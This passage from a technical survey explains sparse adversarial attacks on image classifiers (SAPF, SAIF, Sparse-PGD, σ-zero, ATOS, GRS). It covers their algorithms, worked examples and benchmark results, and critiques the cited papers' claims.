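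1. Minimize $\|\delta\|_0 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\delta - v + s\|_2^2$ over δ. The exact solution is hard thresholding of v − s with a cutoff of $\sqrt{2/\rho}$.
2. Use the Adam optimizer to find a v that lowers the Carlini–Wagner logit loss and stays close to δ + s.
3. Add δ − v to s, which pushes the copies together in the next iteration.

The constant ρ sets the cutoff. The search for ρ starts at 3 on MNIST, where only changes above 0.82 are kept, and at 40 on CIFAR-10, where the cutoff is 0.22. With random targets, the attack changed an average of 15.7 pixels on MNIST and 18.8 on CIFAR-10, compared with 17.5 and 19.6 for the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack. These small gains took up to 90,000 gradient steps per target (nine values of ρ, ten iterations for each value and 1,000 Adam steps per iteration).

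*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out that the multipliers in this attack only make the two copies agree. Misclassification still depends on the Carlini–Wagner penalty and its weight. The paper also notes that the attack had no public implementation. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) applied ADMM to groups of neighbouring pixels instead of individual pixels.

Because the L0 count is part of the objective in Zhao and colleagues' attack, a user can't set the number of changes exactly. In 2020, Fan, Wu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, proposed an attack (SAPF) that fixes this number through a mask:

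$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \|m \odot p\|_2^2 + \lambda L(x + m \odot p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i = k, \quad m_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

L is the attack's loss, and the mask here selects features rather than pixels. This is a mixed-integer problem, since m is binary and p is continuous. To use gradients, SAPF replaces the binary requirement with two continuous ones. The mask must lie in the cube $[0,1]^d$ and on the sphere around the cube's centre that passes through its corners. Only the corners, where every entry is 0 or 1, satisfy both conditions. ADMM keeps one copy of the mask in the cube and another on the sphere, and reduces the difference between them.

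SAPF's main experiments hardly tested sparse budgets. Fan and colleagues chose k to match their own run of the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, which changed an average of 603 features per CIFAR-10 image. Carlini and Wagner had reported changing only 13 pixels. SAPF changed 539 features, or 18% of the image, with roughly half the L2 norm, and could take 240,000 gradient steps per target. In *SAIF*, Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) tested SAPF on ImageNet with budgets of 100 to 5,000 features, and it failed at every budget.

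SAIF, their own attack, is much faster and usually converges in about 20 iterations. It allows mask entries between 0 and 1 and limits their sum to k. In each iteration, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm finds the k entries with the most favourable gradients and moves the mask partway towards selecting them, while a similar step updates the magnitudes. In a targeted test on Inception v3 with a budget of 100 features, SAIF succeeded on 56% of images, compared with 0.4% for the best of three rival attacks.

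However, a mask whose entries sum to k can still change more than k pixels. If k = 2 and the mask moves halfway from selecting pixels 1 and 2 to selecting pixels 3 and 4, all four entries become ½. Their sum is still 2, but four pixels change.

### One iteration of Sparse-PGD

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, took the separate mask and magnitude from SAIF but kept the mask strictly binary. Behind it, Sparse-PGD stores a real-valued score $\tilde m_i$ for each pixel. The scores and magnitudes start at random values, and each iteration works as follows:

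1. Select the k pixels with the highest scores and set the rest of the mask to 0.
2. Run the image x + m ⊙ p through the network and stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise, compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the perturbation.
3. Move the magnitudes by α = 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them to the valid range.
4. Using the magnitudes from before step 3, update the scores by
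$$\tilde m_i \leftarrow \tilde m_i + \beta\,\frac{d_i}{\|d\|_2}, \qquad d_i = \sigma'(\tilde m_i)\sum_c g_{ic}\,p_{ic},$$
where c runs over the colour channels.
5. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations, draw new random scores but keep the magnitudes.

Here σ is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. Selecting the top k has no useful gradient because a small change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged. For the score update, Sparse-PGD therefore ignores the selection and treats pixel i as if its change were $\sigma(\tilde m_i)\,p_i$. The chain rule then gives the formula in step 4.

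The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect which pixels a given set of scores selects. It affects the attack only through its slope σ′, which is ¼ at a score of zero and close to zero for very high or very low scores, so pixels with extreme scores respond weakly to the gradient. The step size β is 0.25 times the square root of the number of pixels, or 8 on CIFAR-10, so a typical score changes by about 0.25 per iteration regardless of image size.

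The sum $\sum_c g_{ic}p_{ic}$ estimates how much pixel i's proposed change adds to the loss if the pixel is selected, or would add if it were. A pixel outside the mask can therefore gain score over many iterations until it displaces a selected one. In PGD₀, the projection prevents this. The mask can still stop changing if the scores drift far apart, so step 5 replaces them.

### An update on four pixels

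This example uses a 2×2 greyscale image with k = 2 and β = 0.25 × √4 = 0.5. The original pixel values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, so none of the changes below needs clipping.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stored change p | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| Gradient g | 1.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| d = σ′ × g × p | 0.144 | −0.050 | 0.250 | 0.073 |
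| Score update | +0.24 | −0.08 | +0.41 | +0.12 |
| New score | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| New mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New p, projected gradient | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| New p, unprojected gradient | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.45 |

Pixel B was brighter than in the original image, but its gradient now points toward darkening it, so its score falls. Pixel C is unchanged in the current image, but its stored change would darken it, and its gradient is large in that direction. C therefore replaces B and immediately changes by at least 0.5. Pixel D is still not selected, but its score rises and carries over to the next iteration.

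### Projected and unprojected gradients

The last two rows of the table come from two versions of step 3. The projected version multiplies the gradient by the mask, so it updates the stored changes only for selected pixels. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by σ(m̃), which is positive for every pixel, so it updates the stored changes for all pixels. The step uses only the gradient's sign, so the size of σ(m̃) has no effect, and both versions update selected pixels in the same way.

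Zhong and colleagues describe the projected gradient as better at exploitation, because it matches the image the network received, and the unprojected gradient as better at exploration. The example suggests how each can go wrong. If C's stored change had been +0.1, the most it can brighten, instead of −0.5, its product with the gradient would be −0.2 instead of +1, and its score would fall even though darkening C would help. The projected version can't correct the stored change until the mask selects C. The unprojected version would correct it in a single step, to −0.15, but it also corrects the stored changes of all the other pixels, so nearly all of them look useful. If the gradient is a poor guide to full-sized changes, the attack may then keep swapping in pixels that don't help.

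Which problem matters more depends on the model. When attacks could change 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the projected version reduced robust accuracy to 9% to 10% on four networks trained against L∞ perturbations, while the unprojected version reduced it to about 15%. The unprojected version was slightly stronger on three of four networks trained against L2 perturbations. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also found that neither version was stronger on every model.

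### Results against other sparse attacks

Zhong and colleagues ran Sparse-PGD for 10,000 iterations on the whole CIFAR-10 test set with budgets of 10, 15 and 20 pixels, and on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 10. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for some of the CIFAR-10 networks at k = 20. The last network is sTRADES, which they trained against Sparse-PGD.

| Training | SparseFool | PGD₀ | SAIF | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected |
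|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against L∞ | 52.6 | 25.2 | 40.4 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 15.6 |
| Against L2 | 55.0 | 17.2 | 48.0 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Against L1 | 65.4 | 39.8 | 55.6 | 25.0 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Against PGD₀, with TRADES | 85.1 | 61.1 | 67.9 | 4.9 | 27.3 | 37.9 |
| sTRADES | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 61.8 | 84.6 | 81.7 |

The better version of Sparse-PGD beat the other gradient attacks on every network in the table, often by a wide margin. A lack of steps doesn't explain PGD₀'s deficit. According to Zhong and Liu, it took up to 15,000 gradient steps per image, over one untargeted and nine targeted attempts, each with five restarts of 300 iterations. SparseFool doesn't work to a fixed budget, so the test cut its perturbations down to 20 pixels afterwards, which made its task harder than usual. SAIF had only 3,000 steps, though that was far more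 than its usual 100.

Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS both had 10,000 iterations, which gave Sparse-PGD more computation because each of its iterations needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass. Even so, on 1,000 images and the sTRADES network, the projected version of Sparse-PGD took 42 minutes and Sparse-RS took 59. PGD₀ took 750 minutes, far more than its extra steps can explain, so these times partly reflect differences in implementation.

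Gradients helped more on larger images, where a random search has many more pixels to choose from. Zhong and colleagues tested 500 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and let each attack change up to 200 pixels. An L1-trained network had a robust accuracy of 18.6% under the projected version and 50.2% under Sparse-RS. On a traffic-sign dataset with a budget of 600 pixels, an ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0.3% under the projected version and 18.0% under Sparse-RS.

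On an ImageNet-100 network trained against Sparse-PGD, SAIF reduced accuracy to 69.0%, while neither version of Sparse-PGD reduced it below 77.8%. This result, from Zhong and colleagues' own experiments, contradicts their claim that Sparse-PGD always performs best among white-box attacks.

The transfer test is also hard to interpret. Perturbations that the unprojected version built on a ResNet-18 fooled VGG11 on 56.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 37.4% for Sparse-RS. But in the same test, Sparse-RS fooled the ResNet-18 itself on only 33.0% of images, whereas in the main experiment it fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 on practically every image with the same budget. The two experiments must have differed in some important way.

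### Which parts matter

An ablation started from PGD₀ without restarts and added the parts of Sparse-PGD one at a time. It used the projected version, with a budget of 20 pixels, on a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 perturbations.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD₀ without restarts | 49.4% |
| Adding separate mask and magnitude | 58.0% |
| Adding continuous scores | 33.9% |
| Adding fresh random scores when the mask stalls | 18.1% |

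Separating mask and magnitude alone made the attack weaker. The separation helped only once continuous scores let the attack accumulate evidence about unselected pixels. Reinitializing the scores then cut the classifier's remaining accuracy by almost half, so even with these scores, the attack often gets stuck on a poor set of pixels. Over 10,000 iterations, it can try hundreds or thousands of new starting masks while keeping the magnitudes it has already learned.

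The exact settings mattered much less. Zhong and Liu tried restarting after 1 to 10 unchanged iterations, and robust accuracy stayed between 18.1% and 18.5%. Changing α or β by a factor of four in either direction raised robust accuracy by at most three points.

### Sparse-AutoAttack

Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Each attack skips images that an earlier one has already broken, which saves time without changing the result. All three attacks are untargeted. Zhong and colleagues left out the adaptive step sizes, momentum and ratio-based loss of the original AutoAttack because these did not help under L0.

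The ensemble needs a gradient-free attack because some networks have gradients that are misleading for both versions of Sparse-PGD. The network trained against PGD₀ with TRADES kept 27.3% accuracy under the projected version, but only 4.9% under Sparse-RS. Zhong and colleagues attribute such gradient masking to the projection onto a nonconvex set, which can make an update's direction very different from the gradient's. Sparse-PGD also accepts every update, even one that lowers the loss. Sparse-RS tries random changes and keeps only those that improve its objective, so misleading gradients can't affect it.

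Combining the attacks in sAA was only slightly more effective than using the best single attack. On the CIFAR-10 networks at k = 20, robust accuracy under sAA was at most 1.8 points lower than under its strongest member. But the strongest member varied, and using Sparse-RS alone overstated robustness by up to 8 points, while using projected Sparse-PGD alone overstated it by almost 40. The main benefit of sAA is that a tester doesn't need to know in advance which attack suits a model.

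### Training against Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD's advantage over Sparse-RS is largest below 1,000 iterations, which made it practical to run inside a training loop. Zhong and colleagues used 20 iterations per batch to train sAT, with ordinary adversarial training, and sTRADES, with TRADES. For each batch, the attack used one of the two gradients at random, and on CIFAR-10 it could change 120 pixels, six times the test budget. At k = 20, robust accuracy under sAA was 36.2% for sAT and 61.7% for sTRADES, compared with 16.9% for the best network trained against L1. Using only the projected gradient reduced sTRADES's robust accuracy to 41.5%, and training at the test budget reduced it to 34.0%.

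The 61.7% figure depends almost entirely on Sparse-RS, since Sparse-PGD does badly against networks trained on its own perturbations. Zhong and colleagues found that Sparse-RS was still succeeding on additional images when it reached its limit of 10,000 queries, so the network's true robustness is probably lower.

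## σ-zero: descending a smooth approximation of the L0 count (2024–2025)

Sparse-PGD needs a new run for every budget. σ-zero, which Cinà and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, looks for the smallest perturbation instead. It replaces the L0 count with a smooth function, follows that function's gradient, and sets small changes to zero after every step. The attack is untargeted and counts features rather than pixels.

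### A count with a slope

The L0 count adds 1 for every nonzero change, which is the same as adding $\text{sign}(\delta_i)^2$. Cinà and colleagues replace $\text{sign}(\delta_i)$ with $\delta_i/\sqrt{\delta_i^2+\sigma}$, where σ is a small positive constant. Squaring this and adding over all features gives the smooth count

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}.$$

By the quotient rule, its slope with respect to one change is

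$$\frac{\partial \hat\ell_0}{\partial \delta_i} = \frac{2\sigma\delta_i}{(\delta_i^2+\sigma)^2}.$$

With the default σ = 0.001, changes of different sizes contribute as follows:

| Change | Contribution to the smooth count | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.65 |
| 0.018 | 0.25 | 20.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slope is greatest at $\sqrt{\sigma/3}$, or about 0.018, which is roughly 5 levels on the 0–255 scale. For much larger changes it is close to $2\sigma/\delta_i^3$, so a change of 0.5 is barely pulled towards zero. The smooth count therefore imitates the L0 count better than the L1 norm does, because the L1 norm pulls equally on every nonzero change. For much smaller changes the slope is close to $2\delta_i/\sigma$ and fades as the change shrinks, as it does for the squared L2 norm. Gradient descent on the smooth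 count alone therefore shrinks small changes but doesn't make them exactly zero.

### Why there is no constant c

σ-zero minimizes

$$L(x+\delta) + \frac{1}{d}\,\hat\ell_0(\delta), \qquad L(x+\delta) = \max(m(x+\delta),\,0) + [\text{label still correct}],$$

where m is the margin, d is the number of features, and the bracket is 1 if the label is still correct and 0 otherwise. The loss L is zero after a success and at least 1 before it. The smooth count divided by d is always below 1. Every adversarial example therefore has a lower objective than every image that the network still classifies correctly.

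The Carlini–Wagner objective has this property only if c is large enough. Suppose an image has a margin of 1.5 and the nearest adversarial example is at a squared L2 distance of 0.25. With c = 0.1, the objective is 0.15 for the unchanged image and 0.25 for the adversarial example, so the attack fails even if it finds the minimum. σ-zero's objective is 2.5 for the unchanged image and less than 0.007 for an adversarial example that changes 20 of 3,072 features.

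The extra 1 in the loss does not affect the steps, because the attack sets its gradient to zero. Dividing the smooth count by d guides the steps by limiting the count's slope, which on CIFAR-10 is at most 20.5/3,072, or 0.007 per feature. If changing ten features by at most 1 each can lower the margin by 1, the average slope of the margin along those changes is at least 0.1. The margin therefore dominates the gradient until the attack succeeds, when the loss becomes flat and only the smooth count has a gradient. The attack automatically switches between reducing the margin and removing changes, so it needs no search over c.

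### The algorithm

σ-zero starts with δ = 0, a step size of η = 1 and a threshold of τ = 0.3. It then repeats these steps for 1,000 iterations:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry, so that the largest entry becomes 1 or −1.
2. Move δ against this gradient by η, and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than τ to zero.
4. Reduce η slightly, following a cosine curve.
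5. If the label is now wrong, raise τ by tη, where t = 0.01. Otherwise, lower τ by the same amount.
6. Save δ if it succeeds with fewer changed features than any earlier solution.

The threshold rises and falls much like the budget in the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, but it sets a minimum size for each change rather than a maximum number of changes. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, which uses a photograph of a frog, an early iterate changed 2,813 features without changing the label. A later one changed 1,381 features and changed the prediction to "chameleon", and the last changed only 52.

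The three-feature classifier from the first section shows why the clipping comes before the threshold. The attack must lower the margin by 1.5, and changing feature 3 alone is enough.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Room to decrease | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Normalized gradient | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Decrease after step 1 and clipping | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
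| After the threshold of 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Decrease after step 2 and clipping | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| After the threshold of 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Features 1 and 2 have larger gradients, but they reach the limits of their allowed range before their changes reach the threshold. Feature 3 remains, and changing it crosses the decision boundary in the second step, which gives the best possible solution. In the same example, PGD₀ with small steps kept selecting feature 1.

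The third step undoes this solution. Only the smooth count now has a gradient, and normalization scales its single nonzero entry to magnitude 1. A step of 1 moves the change in feature 3 from −0.9 to +0.1, and the threshold then sets it to zero. While η is large, a success can therefore send the search almost back to its start. This takes extra iterations, but the attack has already saved the solution.

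Later steps are smaller. Suppose η has fallen to 0.1, τ is 0.3, and a successful perturbation has changes of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.35. The smallest change has the steepest slope, so it shrinks by 0.1 to 0.25, while the others shrink by 0.006 and 0.035. Because 0.25 is below τ, the attack sets that change to zero. If the label stays wrong, the attack has a solution with two features instead of three. If the original label returns, τ falls by 0.001 and the next step follows the margin again.

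According to the published pseudocode, new features can hardly enter at this stage. A feature that starts from zero can move by at most η = 0.1, so a threshold of 0.3 resets it every time. Lowering τ to 0.1 would take about 200 more failures than successes, and η keeps shrinking in the meantime. σ-zero therefore chooses its features mostly while η is large and later drops or adjusts them, so it could suffer from a milder form of the locking in PGD₀.

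### What each part contributes

Cinà and colleagues switched off parts of the attack and tested it on two CIFAR-10 networks. Their table labels one network as trained against L∞ perturbations and the other as undefended. These labels are probably wrong, because the full attack's results are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for two networks trained against L1 perturbations. Every version of the attack eventually fooled both networks on all images. The cells give the success rate at 50 features and the median number of changed features, out of 3,072.

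| Parts in use, besides the smooth count | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.95% / 3,004 | 23.78% / 3,064 |
| Normalization | 12.95% / 3,070 | 23.78% / 3,068 |
| Fixed threshold | 13.23% / 505 | 32.84% / 144 |
| Adaptive threshold | 39.76% / 65 | 52.83% / 46 |
| Normalization and fixed threshold | 71.66% / 32 | 79.83% / 21 |
| Normalization and adaptive threshold (σ-zero) | 73.02% / 32 | 82.92% / 20 |

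Without a threshold, the attack changes nearly every feature by a small amount, as expected given that the slope fades near zero. The success rates of 12.95% and 23.78% appear to come entirely from images that the networks misclassified before the attack. The threshold produces the exact zeros, and even a fixed threshold removes most of the changes.

Cinà and colleagues say that normalization speeds up convergence, but the table suggests it has a larger role. With a fixed threshold, it reduces the median on the first network from 505 features to 32. The gradient sizes may explain why. After a success, every remaining change is at least 0.3, where the smooth count's slope is 0.07 or less. Dividing that slope by 3,072 gives about 0.00002, so a thousand unnormalized steps would move a feature by less than 0.03, and the attack would practically stop at its first success. Normalization makes the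 steps large enough to remove a feature.

The adaptive threshold is another remedy, because a rising τ removes features even if the gradient barely moves them. Without normalization, it cuts the median on the first network from 505 to 65. With normalization, it adds only 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points at a budget of 50 features. At 10 features, the fixed threshold is slightly better on the first network, with 21.89% against 21.68%.

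Cinà and colleagues conclude that every component is essential, but all six versions in their ablation include the smooth L0 count, so the ablation doesn't measure how much that count contributes. An attack with normalization and an adaptive threshold τ could also remove features after a success without the smooth count, by raising τ until the label changes back.

### Sensitivity to settings

The exact form of the smooth count matters little, at least on most networks. Cinà and colleagues tried seven values of σ and six starting thresholds from 0 to 0.5, using 1,000 images for each of two networks. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the success rate at 24 features stayed between 71.7% and 74.8% for every σ from 10⁻⁷ to 0.01, and the median stayed at 12 or 13 features. With σ = 0.1, the rate fell to 66.2–69.8%. On an undefended ImageNet network, the rate was 81.8–84.8% for every σ except 10⁻⁷,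 where it was about 75%.

Normalization explains most of this. After a success, the remaining changes are usually large compared with $\sqrt{\sigma}$, so each slope is close to $2\sigma/\delta_i^3$. The factor $2\sigma$ is the same for every feature, and dividing by the largest entry cancels it, so changing $\sigma$ has almost no effect on the step.

The starting threshold matters little because τ can move by 0.01 per iteration at first, so about thirty early failures can lower it from 0.3 to zero. On the CIFAR-10 network, starting at 0.5 instead of 0.3 would have raised the success rate at 50 features by about two points. Results were similar at all tested values of the adjustment factor t up to 0.1. Cutting the run to 100 iterations had a larger effect. The attack still found an adversarial example for every image, but the median number of changed features rose from 32 to 43 on the first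 network in the ablation and from 5 to 10 on the undefended ImageNet network.

The default settings fail on some networks. When Cinà and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks trained against L0 perturbations, the defaults gave medians of 144 and 187 changed features. With σ = 1 and a starting threshold of 0.1, the medians fell to 27 and 22. It is unclear why this helps, since at σ = 1 the slope is steepest for changes of 0.58 and the function behaves more like the squared L2 norm than like a count. A tester who relied on the defaults would have greatly overestimated these networks' robustness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that σ-zero, allowed 20 pixels, left accuracies of 78.4% on sAT and 85.8% on sTRADES, but those figures may partly reflect the settings.

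### ATOS: from features to pixels and groups

Under σ-zero's objective, changing a second channel of the same pixel costs as much as changing a new pixel. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, smooth the count over groups of features instead. Their attack, ATOS (Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity), minimizes

$$\text{CE}(x+\delta,\,t) + \lambda_s \sum_G \Big(1 - e^{-\|\delta_G\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)}\Big) + \lambda_\infty\, r_\infty(\delta),$$

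subject to the box constraint. CE is the cross-entropy for the target class t, and $\delta_G$ contains the changes in group G. The last term is optional and approximates the largest single change, so that its gradient mainly reduces the most visible changes. For an untargeted attack, t is the most probable wrong class at each iteration.

The middle term is close to 0 for an unchanged group and close to 1 for a group with any substantial change. If each pixel's three channels form a group and σ = 0.03, the term is 0.996 when one channel changes by 0.1 and 1.000 when all three do. σ-zero's smooth count gives 0.909 and 2.73 for the same changes. With one feature per group, ATOS approximates the number of changed features.

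To concentrate changes in a few regions, ATOS uses overlapping square windows as groups. On CIFAR-10, the windows are 4×4 pixels and neighbouring windows are offset by one pixel, so each pixel that isn't near the border lies in 16 windows. Changing two distant pixels affects 32 windows, but changing two adjacent ones affects only 20, so compact perturbations are penalized less. On ImageNet, the windows are 16×16 pixels and offset by two pixels.

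ATOS starts with a large σ, for which the group term behaves like a squared L2 norm, and usually halves σ after every 200 iterations. For pixels, σ starts at about 1.7 and reaches 0.003 in the tenth stage. ATOS doesn't use a threshold during the run, but at the end it rounds the image to 256 brightness levels, which sets changes smaller than about 0.002 to zero. ATOS still searches over the cross-entropy weight, which σ-zero eliminated. If the rounded image doesn't have the target label, the attack increases this weight, typically by a factor of two, and starts again from the original image.

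### The convergence claim

Heshmati and colleagues prove that the group term is convex when σ is large enough. For separate groups of n features whose changes are at most $\delta_{\max}$, the condition is $\sigma \ge \delta_{\max}\sqrt{n}$, which gives the starting value of 1.7 for colour pixels. For smaller σ, they bound how fast the term's gradient can change and use this bound to derive a safe step size.

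The main theorem states that the iterates converge to a critical point under two conditions. The sequence must have at least one finite limit point, which the box constraint ensures. The objective must also satisfy the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which rules out functions so flat near their critical points that descent could keep moving without converging. The critical point need not be a minimum, and it need not be sparse or even adversarial.

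At best, the theorem describes a single stage of the attack with a fixed objective. The algorithm changes σ between stages, may change the target class between iterations, and rounds the image at the end. The step-size bound also covers only the group term, not the network's cross-entropy, and a ReLU network's gradient can be discontinuous.

### Results for pixels and groups

Heshmati and colleagues tested ATOS on all correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images for a small convolutional network and on 1,000 images for each of two ImageNet networks. They compared it with PGD₀ and GSA-SCAD, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers that gradually makes a dense perturbation sparse. The table cells give the numbers of changed pixels and features. All success rates were at least 99.9%.

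| Network and target | PGD₀ | GSA-SCAD | ATOS for features | ATOS for pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 7 / 21 | 15 / 21 | 10 / 14 | 6 / 18 |
| CIFAR-10, least likely class | 22 / 65 | 38 / 51 | 25 / 35 | 16 / 47 |
| ResNet-152, any wrong class | 393 / 1,179 | 503 / 548 | 131 / 141 | 98 / 256 |
| ResNet-152, least likely class | 2,496 / 7,478 | 1,338 / 1,532 | 596 / 691 | 396 / 1,160 |
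| Vision transformer, any wrong class | 170 / 509 | 142 / 165 | 283 / 371 | 211 / 605 |
| Vision transformer, least likely class | 2,966 / 8,883 | 520 / 631 | 705 / 899 | 501 / 1,475 |

Choosing the right groups clearly matters. The pixel version of ATOS changes fewer pixels than the feature version in every row, and the feature version changes fewer features. The pixel version also changes fewer pixels than both rivals in five of the six rows, by a wide margin on ResNet-152. In the sixth, the untargeted test on the vision transformer, both rivals change fewer pixels. This contradicts Heshmati and colleagues' statement that the only exception was on ResNet-152.

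Making the changes fainter requires many more of them. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty on the largest change reduced it to 0.032 on average, but the untargeted pixel version then changed 48 pixels instead of 6. Heshmati and colleagues chose the weights separately for each network and kind of attack, and did not compare ATOS with σ-zero or Sparse-PGD.

For overlapping groups, the strongest competing method was GSE, an earlier group-sparse attack. In untargeted tests on ResNet-152, ATOS changed more pixels than GSE (666 compared with 558), but its changes were more tightly clustered, touching 998 of the overlapping 8×8 windows used for measurement, compared with 1,392 for GSE. ATOS succeeded on every image and GSE on 98.4% of them.

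For the vision transformer, ATOS reportedly changed 860 pixels and touched exactly 860 windows, and the two counts are also equal, at 2,644, for the least likely class. At least one count in each pair is probably wrong, because a single changed pixel away from the border touches 64 windows, and even a solid square of 29×29 pixels (841 in total) touches 1,296.

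## Measuring when the gradient can be trusted (2026)

Most gradient attacks under an L0 limit use the gradient to predict the effect of a large change to a pixel, then make the change without checking that it helps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, from November 2026, measures how reliable these predictions are. The results led to Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), an attack with a fixed pixel budget. It uses the gradient to suggest changes but keeps them only if the margin falls.

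### Gradient masking under a pixel budget

According to Athalye and colleagues, one sign of gradient masking is that black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, beats the white-box Sparse-PGD on sAT and sTRADES, the two networks trained on Sparse-PGD's adversarial examples.

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, report a more extreme case. To save time, they trained a CIFAR-10 network against one step of Sparse-PGD instead of the usual 20. The one-step attack raised the network's accuracy from 77.5% on unmodified images to 90.4%, while sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to 0%. Scaling down the one-step perturbations never reduced accuracy below 69.1%, and sparse-AutoAttack changed mostly different pixels from those the one-step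 attack changed. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack fails mainly because it changes the wrong pixels, rather than because it changes pixels by the wrong amount.

Under an L0 limit, however, a black-box attack may beat a gradient attack either because the network's gradients are misleading or because the gradient attack uses good gradients badly. Random search also beat the gradient attacks that Croce and colleagues ran on ordinary ImageNet networks, which had no defence that could mask gradients. Zhong and Liu attribute the gradient attacks' weakness to the projection onto a nonconvex set, whereas *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attributes it to accepting every update.

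### Proposing and accepting changes

*FocusBranch* (2026), a paper on verifying L0 robustness, divides sparse attacks into local searches and continuous approximations that use gradient descent. The GRS paper treats both kinds as local searches. The search state is the k changed pixels and their new values. At each step, the attack proposes a new state and accepts or rejects it.

Sparse-PGD computes each proposed change from the gradient and always accepts it. Sparse-RS swaps randomly chosen pixels, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. *GreedyPixel* (2025) combines the two ideas by ranking pixels with a substitute model's gradients and testing changes on the real model, but it ranks the pixels only once, at the original image.

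A simple model shows how much the acceptance rule can matter. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attack may change 20, and it succeeds once 10 of those are helpful. The gradient contains no information about which pixels are helpful. If the attack accepts every proposal, each set of 20 pixels is effectively a fresh guess, and its chance of success is at most

$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8}.$$

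This is about one success in 7 × 10⁷ steps. Now suppose the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements. With j helpful pixels already in the set, a swap improves it if it removes one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − j remaining helpful ones. The probability is

$$\frac{20-j}{20}\cdot\frac{50-j}{1004}.$$

The search takes about 20 steps on average to find its first helpful pixel and 45 to find its tenth, or about 300 steps to find all ten. This is much faster than finding all ten at once because the search keeps each helpful pixel it finds. Croce and colleagues had already derived the same kind of sum for Sparse-RS on a linear classifier with binary inputs.

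The model assumes that every helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, regardless of which others have changed, and that each new pixel immediately gets its best value. The additivity assumption held up well for single swaps on real networks, where the combined effect of adding one pixel and removing another correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of their separate effects. This doesn't test whether the effects of ten changes add up equally well. In the model, an improving swap also always exists, so it leaves out the main risk of a greedy search, getting stuck.

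### How wrong a prediction can be

Let $g_i$ be the margin's gradient with respect to pixel i, and v the change to that pixel. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by $\langle g_i, v\rangle$, the sum over channels of gradient times change. To bound the error, imagine making the change gradually, with a fraction t of it complete. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda_i$ per unit of distance, it has changed by at most $\lambda_i t\|v\|_2$ at that point. Adding up the resulting errors along the way gives

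$$|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle| \le \int_0^1 \lambda_i t\,\|v\|_2^2\,dt = \frac{\lambda_i\|v\|_2^2}{2} \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2},$$

where Δm is the true change in the margin and C is the number of channels. The last step uses the fact that no channel can change by more than 1.

Suppose the gradient predicts that changing a colour pixel will lower the margin by 0.4. If $\lambda_i$ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.3, so the margin must fall by at least 0.1. If $\lambda_i$ is 0.4, the error can be as large as 0.6, so the margin could fall by as much as 1.0 or rise by as much as 0.2.

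This problem is much smaller for attacks that change each value by at most 8/255. The predicted effect is proportional to the size of the change, while the error bound is proportional to its square. Relative to the predicted effect, the bound is therefore about 32 times larger for a change from black to white than for a change of 8/255.

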